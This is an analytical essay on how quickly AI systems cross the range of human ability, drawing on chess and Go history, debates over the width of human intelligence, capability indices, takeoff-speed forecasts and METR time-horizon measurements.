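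In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace concluded that hardware probably accounted for around half of the progress in both chess and Go, but called the chess estimates "very noisy". *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the approach as estimating what hardware contributed and attributing the remaining Elo gains to software, so an error in the hardware estimate produces an opposite error in the software estimate.

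### Old engines on new machines

A more direct test is to run old and new engines on both old and new hardware. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered a prize for such a test and proposed two matches. In the first, both engines run on old hardware, and the tester reduces the modern engine's computing power until the two play equally well. In the second, both run on modern hardware, and the tester increases the old engine's computing power until they play equally well.

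The two matches could have very different results. In Christiano's illustration, a new engine needs only 1% of the old machine's computing power to win, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new machine's. This happens because programmers design engines for the computers of their day. A technique that makes good use of a fast machine may help little on a slow one, so some progress depends on hardware and software together.

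*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) measured how much a modern machine improved Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s. Rebel was rated 2415 on a Pentium processor of its time. On the modern machine, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. That result put Rebel at about 2689, or about 941 points below Stockfish's rating of 3630. New hardware had therefore closed 274 points, or 23%, of the original 1,215-point gap between Rebel and Stockfish.

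The two starting ratings came from different lists, so the 23% is uncertain. If one list ran 100 points higher than the other, hardware's share would be about 16% or 28%, depending on which list was higher.

Hippke also compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with one from 2021. Hardware eight times as fast raised the old version's rating by 189 points. That was half of the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, but only 30% of the larger gap in Stockfish's tests against itself. Hippke concluded that software's share of the improvement grows over longer periods, because an old engine gains less from each successive doubling of hardware speed.

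Better software can also make up for slow hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hippke which suggests that a modern engine could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. But programmers used later computers to develop that engine, so the experiment does not completely separate the effects of software and hardware.

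A similar experiment with programs that solve logic problems found that better software and better hardware contributed about equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware.

### Computing power in chess, Go and protein folding

Thompson and colleagues credit hardware with much more. They compared the performance of many programs with the computing power each had used.

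| Domain | Cases | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 GDT points | 87% |

Some of the gains attributed to computing power in the last column may have come from software, which improved over the same period. For chess, Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in positions searched per second, which also rises when programmers write faster code. They acknowledge that their figures include the changes to algorithms that more powerful computers required.

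The protein result is particularly weak because a review of around 200 papers found usable computing figures for only five systems, including both versions of AlphaFold. That is too few to separate the effect of AlphaFold 2's greater computing power from that of its new network design.

Hardware's share of the progress may have no single correct value. For chess up to 2006, about half is a reasonable summary, but anything from a quarter to three-quarters is hard to rule out. Chess may also be an unusual case. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post argued that people choose it for its long and steady record, which a problem solved by one breakthrough would not have.

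### Did self-play, exact scores or human data make the difference?

Self-play lets a program use computing power to generate its own training games. Superhuman chess did not require it, since Deep Blue and Rybka relied on evaluation functions that people had designed. AlphaStar trained against versions of itself but still did not clearly surpass the best StarCraft players.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and became far stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had first trained on them. So human games weren't needed, but we can't tell from this comparison how much self-play added, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design.

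An exact, easily computed score is part of the explanation, because it lets a program check millions of results without human help. That is also why reinforcement learning worked so well on contest problems. But chess and Go had exact scores from the beginning, and programs still took decades. The cleanest evidence that feedback matters comes from KataGo, which took about 1.65 times as long to train to a given strength without detailed score information and with everything else the same.

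The 2026 University of Tokyo examination is a looser comparison. The same ChatGPT model excelled at mathematics but did badly on essays. This may be because mathematics answers are easier to check, but the two kinds of question also test different abilities.

AlexNet beat the 2012 ImageNet runner-up by a wide margin on the same photographs, so the leap came from its method and not from large amounts of human data alone. Data probably matters more when a program cannot generate its own. The weak predictions for RNA fit that explanation, although RNA molecules may also be harder to predict than proteins.

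### Did money and researchers matter?

Grace found that most Go programs before AlphaGo came from individuals, pairs or university groups. DeepMind brought a larger team and much more hardware. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. But Go programs began using deep neural networks at about the same time as DeepMind began investing in Go, and smaller teams were improving their programs with these networks too. This makes the effects of money and new methods hard to separate. The same is true of StarCraft, where fast progress began when a rich laboratory and new methods arrived together.

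Research effort is hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures it by the number of tests run each day on Stockfish's main testing platform, one of the few direct records available. The paper also shows that effort does not produce steady returns. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

Less prominent games show that attention and money are neither enough on their own nor always necessary. Games researchers had given Hex sustained attention, but according to Jones, programs did not surpass people on large boards until 2020. Training Ataraxos to play Stratego cost only a few thousand dollars, though that figure excludes the cost of DeepNash and other earlier work its developers could build on.

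Chess after Deep Blue is a rare case of progress continuing while spending fell. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, then declined. Engines kept gaining rating points at about the same yearly rate, helped by better software and by ordinary processors that were still getting faster.

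## Is the range of human ability narrow or wide?

Chess programs took about half a century to cross the human range, but according to a well-known argument, the range is narrow and AI should cross it quickly. The central idea comes from *My Childhood Role Model* by Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In everyday life, people picture intelligence as a line from a "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. He put the two people close together because their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor ways, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both.

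Yudkowsky did not say in that essay how fast AI would improve, but others drew the conclusion. Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version: "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." The full argument needs three premises:

- Human brains all have nearly the same design.
- Brains with nearly the same design have nearly the same ability, on a scale that also covers animals and possible machines.
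- The work needed to raise an AI from one level of ability to another depends on how far apart the levels are on that scale.

If all three claims are true, an AI that matches a dull person needs only a little more work to match Einstein. Critics accept that human brains are alike, but they doubt the other two claims.

### Damaged copies of one design

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) argues that the similarity between a dull brain and a brilliant one tells us little about how hard it is to design either. It compares people to rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. One car barely moves because its fuel tank is broken, and a mechanic could repair it in an afternoon because someone has already designed a fast car. An inventor whose first car is equally slow might be two centuries away from building a rocket car. A dull brain may likewise be a damaged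 copy of a brilliant one. A dead person's brain also closely resembles a living person's, but human-level AI did not soon follow the first AI that could do more than a dead brain.

Grace adds that evolution would make people differ in intelligence no matter how hard it was to improve brains. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, natural selection removes some of them, and the balance between the two leaves a range of abilities. This range would be evidence of how hard it is to design better brains only if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to that difficulty.

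Grace's objection removes a reason to expect fast progress, but it does not show that progress will be slow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* therefore adds evidence that the range is wide. It cites a 1957 study by Shockley, in which the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

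However, differences in output can exaggerate differences in ability. Suppose publishing a paper depends on eight skills, and one researcher is a third better than another at each. If the advantages multiply, the better researcher will publish about ten times as many papers ((4/3)^8 ≈ 10).

The slow crossings are stronger evidence because they measure AI progress directly, but most of the early ones were in board games. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently, partly because training may matter less to it. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* may also fit the slow pattern, even though AI took only two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best in 2011. Nobody measured the lower part of the range, but AI Impacts guessed that the full range was at least four times as wide as the gap between weaker champions and the best, which implies a crossing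 of about a decade or more.

### Alexander's four explanations

Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, but then found the evidence of slow crossings convincing too. He considered four ways to explain the conflict.

**Harmful mutations.** Alexander thinks Grace's account may explain why people differ, but not why the differences are so large compared with the gap between people and animals. A mouse still seems much further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein.

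People may be bad at chess because their brains evolved for other tasks. Alexander compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be extremely slow. A chess beginner may be using the brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has learned to use more of its natural power.

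The history of AI gives this idea some support. Chess programs were within the human range almost from the start, while image classifiers spent longer below it than within it. Brains evolved to recognise objects, so even an untrained person does it well.

Alexander himself objected that driving also uses natural abilities, yet self-driving cars seemed to have stalled within the human range. This is a weak counterexample, because part of the human range in driving comes from conditions such as being drunk or tired rather than from differences in ability.

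**Mixed sub-abilities.** An AI system can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and still average within the human range. ChatGPT's uneven results in mathematics and essays on the 2026 University of Tokyo examination fit this pattern well. Alexander was surprised that the average falls within the human range so often. One of his readers replied that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance, so nobody stages a spreadsheet contest between people and computers. This helps explain why we see so many close contests, but not why some stay close for decades.

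The range of human ability may really be wide, because people may be so far above other animals that there is room for enormous differences among them. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach 20 and kept improving at the same rate, it would need another 45 years to reach 200, and would spend most of them within the human range.

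Alexander's evidence for this comes from brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500, so the smallest of the men's brains was 550 to 775 larger than a chimpanzee's. Alexander calls the two differences about the same, which seems generous, and he admits that brain size is a very weak guide to intelligence.

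A measure that adjusts brain size for body size gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from chimpanzee to person is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if you subtract the values (5 against 2), but smaller if you divide them (3 times against 5 times). Alexander did not know which comparison to use, so these figures don't show whether the human range is wide.

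### How much of the range is training?

Barnett argues that people in this debate confuse what someone can do with how well they learn. Magnus Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so his advantage over someone who never plays comes mostly from practice. Barnett thinks people learn at fairly similar rates, and the remaining differences come largely from the kind of damage Grace describes.

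Some studies of students support him. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed more than a million observations from 27 datasets. After lectures and reading, students answered about 65% of questions correctly, with wide differences between them, but then improved at very similar rates with each chance to practise. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found the same pattern in general chemistry. The middle half of the students started between 54% and 69%, and their learning curves were nearly parallel. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali also confirmed the finding in a large sample in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, though they work for a company that sells teaching software.

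In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that this method ignores what students learn before they start practising. A student who understands most of a lecture will start with a high score, and the method counts that as prior knowledge instead of fast learning. This is a serious problem for Barnett's argument, because understanding new material quickly is much of what people mean by intelligence.

Other studies that gave people the same training found larger differences. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, 36 people took a ten-session online Python course. The fastest progressed two and a half times as quickly as the slowest, and scores on the final programming test ranged from 1% to 92%. Differences also depend on the kind of learning. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* found no stable differences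 in how quickly people picked up movement sequences without conscious effort, but clear differences in working memory.

Chess allows a rough comparison between the effect of practice and the effects of everything else. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* describes a survey of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, in which hours of practice had a correlation of 0.42 with chess rating. Practice therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings (0.42 squared). If every member had practised the same number of hours, the typical spread of ratings (the standard deviation) would have shrunk by only about 9%, since √(1 − 0.18) is about 0.91. The true effect of practice is probably larger, because people do not remember their hours exactly and a club leaves out people who have never practised.

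Long practice does not guarantee a high rating either. *Answering research questions without calculating the mean* reports that several players spent more than 20,000 hours on chess without becoming masters. If a master's rating is 2200, they remained at least 680 points, or a third of the range from beginner to record holder, below Carlsen's record. *Checkmate to deliberate practice* (Gobet and Ereku, 2014) also rejects the view that practice explains Carlsen's success.

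Training therefore explains much of the gap between a novice and a master, but a wide range remains among people who have practised a lot. Barnett's distinction is still useful for AI. By his figures, AlphaGo needed 100 million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. The program surpassed the best human players but needed about 2,000 times as many games as Lee, so its learning efficiency remained far below the human range.

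### Is there an absolute scale?

To call the human range narrow or wide, we have to compare the gap between a dull person and Einstein with the gap between a chimpanzee and a dull person. That requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount, as a degree does for temperature. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no such scale exists for AI. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but not necessarily 50% better. Elo ratings measure the odds of winning, which is not quite the same as skill, since the best chess engines never lose to people but aren't infinitely better at chess.

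The Epoch Capabilities Index is one of the most developed attempts at a general scale. Epoch AI combined results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. If α is 1, a model with C equal to D scores 50%, a model one unit higher scores 73%, and a model two units higher scores 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The method's developers acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

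The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale by treating each group as another model. A skilled generalist here means someone with advanced education in a different field.

| Group | Capability | Comparison with models |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 0.55 | Passed in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
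| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Slightly above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Above every model in the data |

On these figures, an expert is exactly halfway between an average adult and a top performer, which suggests a wide range at the top. But most groups have only two to four scores, and the result depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. They removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because the tasks were easy for people and hard for AI. With those eight included, average adults ranked above experts, because average adults had mostly taken tests that people find easy, while experts had mostly taken tests that everyone finds hard.

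The equal gaps also depend on the formula. Raising e to the power of each capability turns differences into ratios of odds. This keeps the groups in the same order, but makes the gap between expert and top performer about seven times the gap between average adult and expert. The essay on the y-axis makes the same objection to the index in general, and notes that a different curve fits the benchmark scores about as well.

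The lab's later version, which separates four kinds of skill, predicts missing scores much better than a single scale, which is evidence that one number leaves out something important. But the data were so sparse that the researchers had to assume experts are at least as good as average adults at every skill.

Neither version can settle Yudkowsky's question, because neither includes animals and the zero point on the single scale is arbitrary. An average adult's score of 0.55 therefore does not mean that average adults have almost no ability.

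AI Impacts suggests measuring the distance between levels of ability by the effort needed to build a machine that reaches each one. This avoids needing a scale of ability, but calendar years are a poor measure of effort because funding and computing power change. By this standard, the human range is wide in chess and much narrower in recognising objects. Nobody has a comparable record for general intelligence that follows machines from below human level to above the best people.

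## Do narrow crossings predict the pace of general AI?

Narrow crossings are a weak guide to the pace of general AI. People have argued for slow progress by pointing to the decades that chess and Go took, and for fast progress by pointing to how quickly one simple program moved far beyond every human Go player. Language models are now a better test than either game because a single system crosses many human ranges. By one estimate, they went from the level of the average person to that of the specialist in about two and a half years, which is far faster than chess but still gradual enough to measure.

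### Adding up slow crossings

Grace's argument for gradual progress is that if AI usually crosses the human range slowly at each narrow skill, general AI should also take some time to get from the level of a barely employable worker to that of an AI researcher. Combining many skills in which AI crosses the range at different times probably wouldn't make the overall change much faster. Grace also saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one.

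Slow narrow crossings imply a slow general one, but fast narrow crossings imply a fast general one only if they happen at about the same time. Suppose general ability is the average of ten skills, and AI begins to cross a new one every three years. If each crossing takes 20 years, the average takes 47 years to go from bottom to top. If each takes only two years, the average still takes 29, because the last crossing doesn't begin until year 27.

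Grace suggested two ways general AI might differ from board games. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in games, while better algorithms or more training data might drive general AI. Human ways of thinking may also gain more from extra computing power than chess programs do. Among people, brain size correlates with intelligence at about 1/3, and the standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average. Doubling a brain's size would be an increase of about seven standard deviations, corresponding to about two standard deviations of intelligence. Grace very roughly equated that gain with 300 Elo points in chess.

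Crossing the human chess range of 2,080 points would take about seven doublings at 300 points per doubling. It would take 35 to 69 doublings at the 30 to 60 points that chess programs gained from doubled hardware. Grace called the correlations behind the brain estimate problematic. The estimate also assumes that a pattern among people whose brains differ by 10 or 20% would hold for a brain twice as large.

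### What AlphaGo Zero added

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention helping people make the next. Yudkowsky expected what he called "foom", in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it outstrips the rest of the world. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that progress in Go favoured his side.

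AlphaGo Zero used no hand-made Go features and none of the opening sequences and tactics that people had developed over centuries, yet it played better than earlier versions. This counts against Hanson's earlier doubt that a system's basic design matters much compared with accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components from many companies.

Yudkowsky also stressed the speed of the change. By his account, Go programs went in about two years from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than people. They did this without redesigning themselves, so fast gains didn't require the self-improvement he had emphasised in the debate. He admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

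Hanson replied that computer science had produced many simple tools that beat people at specific tasks, such as sorting lists or making predictions with linear regression. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was close to the last one needed, because people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools. He thought one capable program built mainly from one simple tool was little evidence about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy.

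The record in Go supports parts of both positions. Human games turned out to be unnecessary for training. But the two years Yudkowsky cites cover only the top of the human range, and the leap to the Lee Sedol match equaled only three to eight years of ordinary progress. By 2019 KataGo was also superhuman, after training on far fewer chips, so neither special hardware nor private expertise kept DeepMind ahead for long.

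Language models fit Hanson's view less well, because broadly the same design can learn to answer legal questions and write olympiad proofs and computer programs. Yudkowsky later wrote that general systems had needed much simpler designs than he had expected. He also moved some way from his original picture, concluding that if AI can make rapid gains just by using more computing power, it might spend some time at useful levels short of superintelligence before any foom begins.

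### The olympiad forecasts of 2021

Yudkowsky had a similar debate in late 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress in fields where many people work and a lot of money is at stake, and thought most large jumps happened in neglected fields. Yudkowsky expected more surprises. He predicted that crossings would keep getting shorter, as they had from chess to Go. Christiano also expected future crossings to take years instead of decades, so we can't use the shorter crossings since then to tell which of them was right.

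Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one testable disagreement, over whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records his probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years.

Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold level in July 2025. Earlier statements had left it unclear whether the deadline was that year's olympiad or the end of the year. Christiano said on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the olympiad. The market later resolved to yes, with his confirmation.

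Both forecasters thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the result was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of their trust. Christiano had proposed such an update in advance, but later agreed with a reader that it was too strong because neither forecaster had thought carefully about the question.

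Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might go from 30% to 50%. But he warned that a gold medal would provide little evidence about progress in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated proofs and there was almost no earlier trend to extend.

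That warning still seems right. The 2025 medals mainly reflected greater reliability, and neither system solved Problem 6, the hardest problem under Christiano's rule.

### How forecasting models use the human range

Some forecasters estimate the pace of general AI from the computing power it would need. Tom Davidson's 2023 model divides AI research and development into many tasks and estimates how much more "effective compute" AI needs to go from performing 20% of them to performing all of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If AI needed 10,000 times more, for example, and effective compute grew tenfold each year, the transition would take four years, or less if partly automated research sped up the growth.

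Chess shows how uncertain such a gap can be. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, which would make the human range in chess a factor of about 400 million. Grace's brain estimate, at 300 points per doubling, would make it about 120, a difference of more than three-million-fold. Neither figure measures training compute, and general research may not resemble either.

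The total compute AI will need and how fast compute grows also matter. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted general AI in 2040. Computing power and software efficiency then grew faster than he expected, and updating the model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Model, released in late 2025 by a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses the human range more directly. It first predicts when AI will automate coding by extending the trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete. It then models "research taste", the judgement researchers use to choose experiments and learn from them.

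The model measures research taste in human standard deviations. It places a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.1 standard deviations above the median and assumes that this researcher's taste is 3.7 times as good as the median researcher's. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies research taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.

One later milestone is an AI researcher whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. If the best human is at the 99.9th percentile, this AI is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, and its research taste is 3.7³, or about 51, times as good as the median researcher's. The model's limit on research taste lowers that number somewhat. No person has come close to this level, so the estimate extends a human scale to three times its observed length. The direct evidence for the scale is a survey with 12 responses, which covers only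 differences within the human range.

The model's results depend heavily on how quickly AI climbs this scale as effective compute grows. That rate amounts to a crossing time, but nobody has measured a full crossing of research taste. So while the first stage extends measurements from one narrow area, software work, the second depends much more on the forecasters' judgement. They acknowledge that many of their settings are intuitive guesses.

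### Testing the idea on language models

A commenter on Grace's essay proposed a better test than chess, where much of the human range comes from practice at that one game. The test would hold task-specific training fixed and measure how quickly AI crosses the human range as its general training improves. Language models come close to meeting these conditions. GPT-4, which was not a separate legal program, did far better than GPT-3.5 on the bar examination.

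The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's trend line, described earlier, takes almost five years to rise from the average person's level to that of top performers, though the last stretch is a projection. This broad crossing takes longer than most recent crossings on single benchmarks, as we'd expect if AI crosses the human range at different times for different skills. But it takes years instead of decades because one system improves at many skills together.

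METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

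| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months. The trend since 2019 was slower, at about seven months per doubling. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent values by up to 20%, or only about a third of one doubling.

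In its May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Any further speed-up or slowdown in the trend would therefore be hard to see.

A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers expect. Margondai and colleagues cite work by Toby Ord showing that METR's data fit a simple model in which an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If the 50% horizon is T, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

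success = (1/2)^(t/T)

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this formula gives an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Margondai and colleagues put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, slightly lower than the formula's third. The 99% figure is much less certain because a few faulty tasks could change it. Still, a model could surpass a professional on a half-day task by METR's measure and fail far too often to work alone.

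### Uneven skill

The average also hides large differences between skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Although two papers are a tiny sample, the study suggests that the agents' research judgement lagged behind their engineering. The AI Futures Model has to estimate this kind of judgement.

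Some weaknesses appear only over long periods. Margondai and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a simple business simulation from 2025 in which every model tested had some runs where it failed and could not recover. These failures had no clear connection with how much text the model could hold in memory. The same review reports that language models in 2024 usually stated 80 to 100% confidence, whether or not they were right. An agent that can't tell when it has made a mistake will have more trouble with a long project than with a series of short tasks.

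AI systems can earn the same score as people on olympiad proofs with a different set of strengths. In the easiest problem of 2025, a person can use one geometric observation to reduce the general case to a small one. Epoch AI found that Google's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this step, probably because they lacked human spatial intuition. They still got full marks, so a system that is weak in one skill can sometimes succeed by another route.

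These gaps can also close quickly. In their July 2026 review, Margondai and colleagues still listed the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles among people's more lasting advantages, but the best models solved most of them that year. So although AI's uneven abilities are a good reason to doubt that it matches people at everything, they give little reason to expect any particular weakness to last.

### Where the comparison may break down

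The early crossings happened separately because the programs could not transfer what they learned from one game to another. General training now lets improvements spread. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, said the company did not use a narrow, task-specific method to reach its 2025 olympiad result. This is the developer's own description, but the broad gains on examinations and programming contests support it. Transfer makes it more likely that many crossings will happen together, which weakens Grace's case for gradual progress.

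A lack of exact scores, by contrast, is a reason to expect slower progress. AlphaZero got a clear result after every game of self-play, while a new research direction may take months to judge, and experts may still disagree about it. Olympiad proofs in ordinary language fall between the two, because computers can't check them automatically but mathematicians have well-developed standards for judging them. Epoch AI took the 2025 gold medals as evidence that AI can be reliable in such a field, at least on problems that aren't too hard. It is less clear that this reliability extends to work where experts lack shared standards.

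The weakest skill may matter more than the average. In the earlier example with ten skills, AI takes 29 years to raise the average from bottom to top if each crossing lasts two years. But if a job requires all ten, AI can't do it until the last crossing begins, and then goes from useless to excellent in two years. A missing skill would therefore delay general AI but make its arrival more sudden. Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2021 that a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is almost worthless economically.

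People can often supply the missing skill, which makes the change more gradual. If AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly and people take as long as before on the rest, the project finishes ten times as fast. For this reason, Christiano expected people and AI together to progress faster than AI alone. But even a perfect AI engineer couldn't make the project more than ten times as fast while people still do the last tenth.

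AI can also speed up its own development, which chess and Go programs never did. In the AI Futures Model, this speedup depends on m, the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β, which measures how much harder further software progress becomes. If improving research taste is the only source of acceleration, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before.

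If m exceeds β by 0.5, for example, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates until it nears physical limits. If m falls short by 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, and progress slows unless computing power or something else makes up the difference. Lifland's settings gave a 38% chance that m was larger, so under those settings research taste alone would more likely than not fail to sustain the feedback.

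Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. That is evidence that AI already does much of the coding. But the remaining work may be harder or more important, and AI may write code that nobody would have paid a person to write, so we can't use the share to work out how much faster research has become. We can't work it out from earlier crossings either, because people did the research behind all of them.
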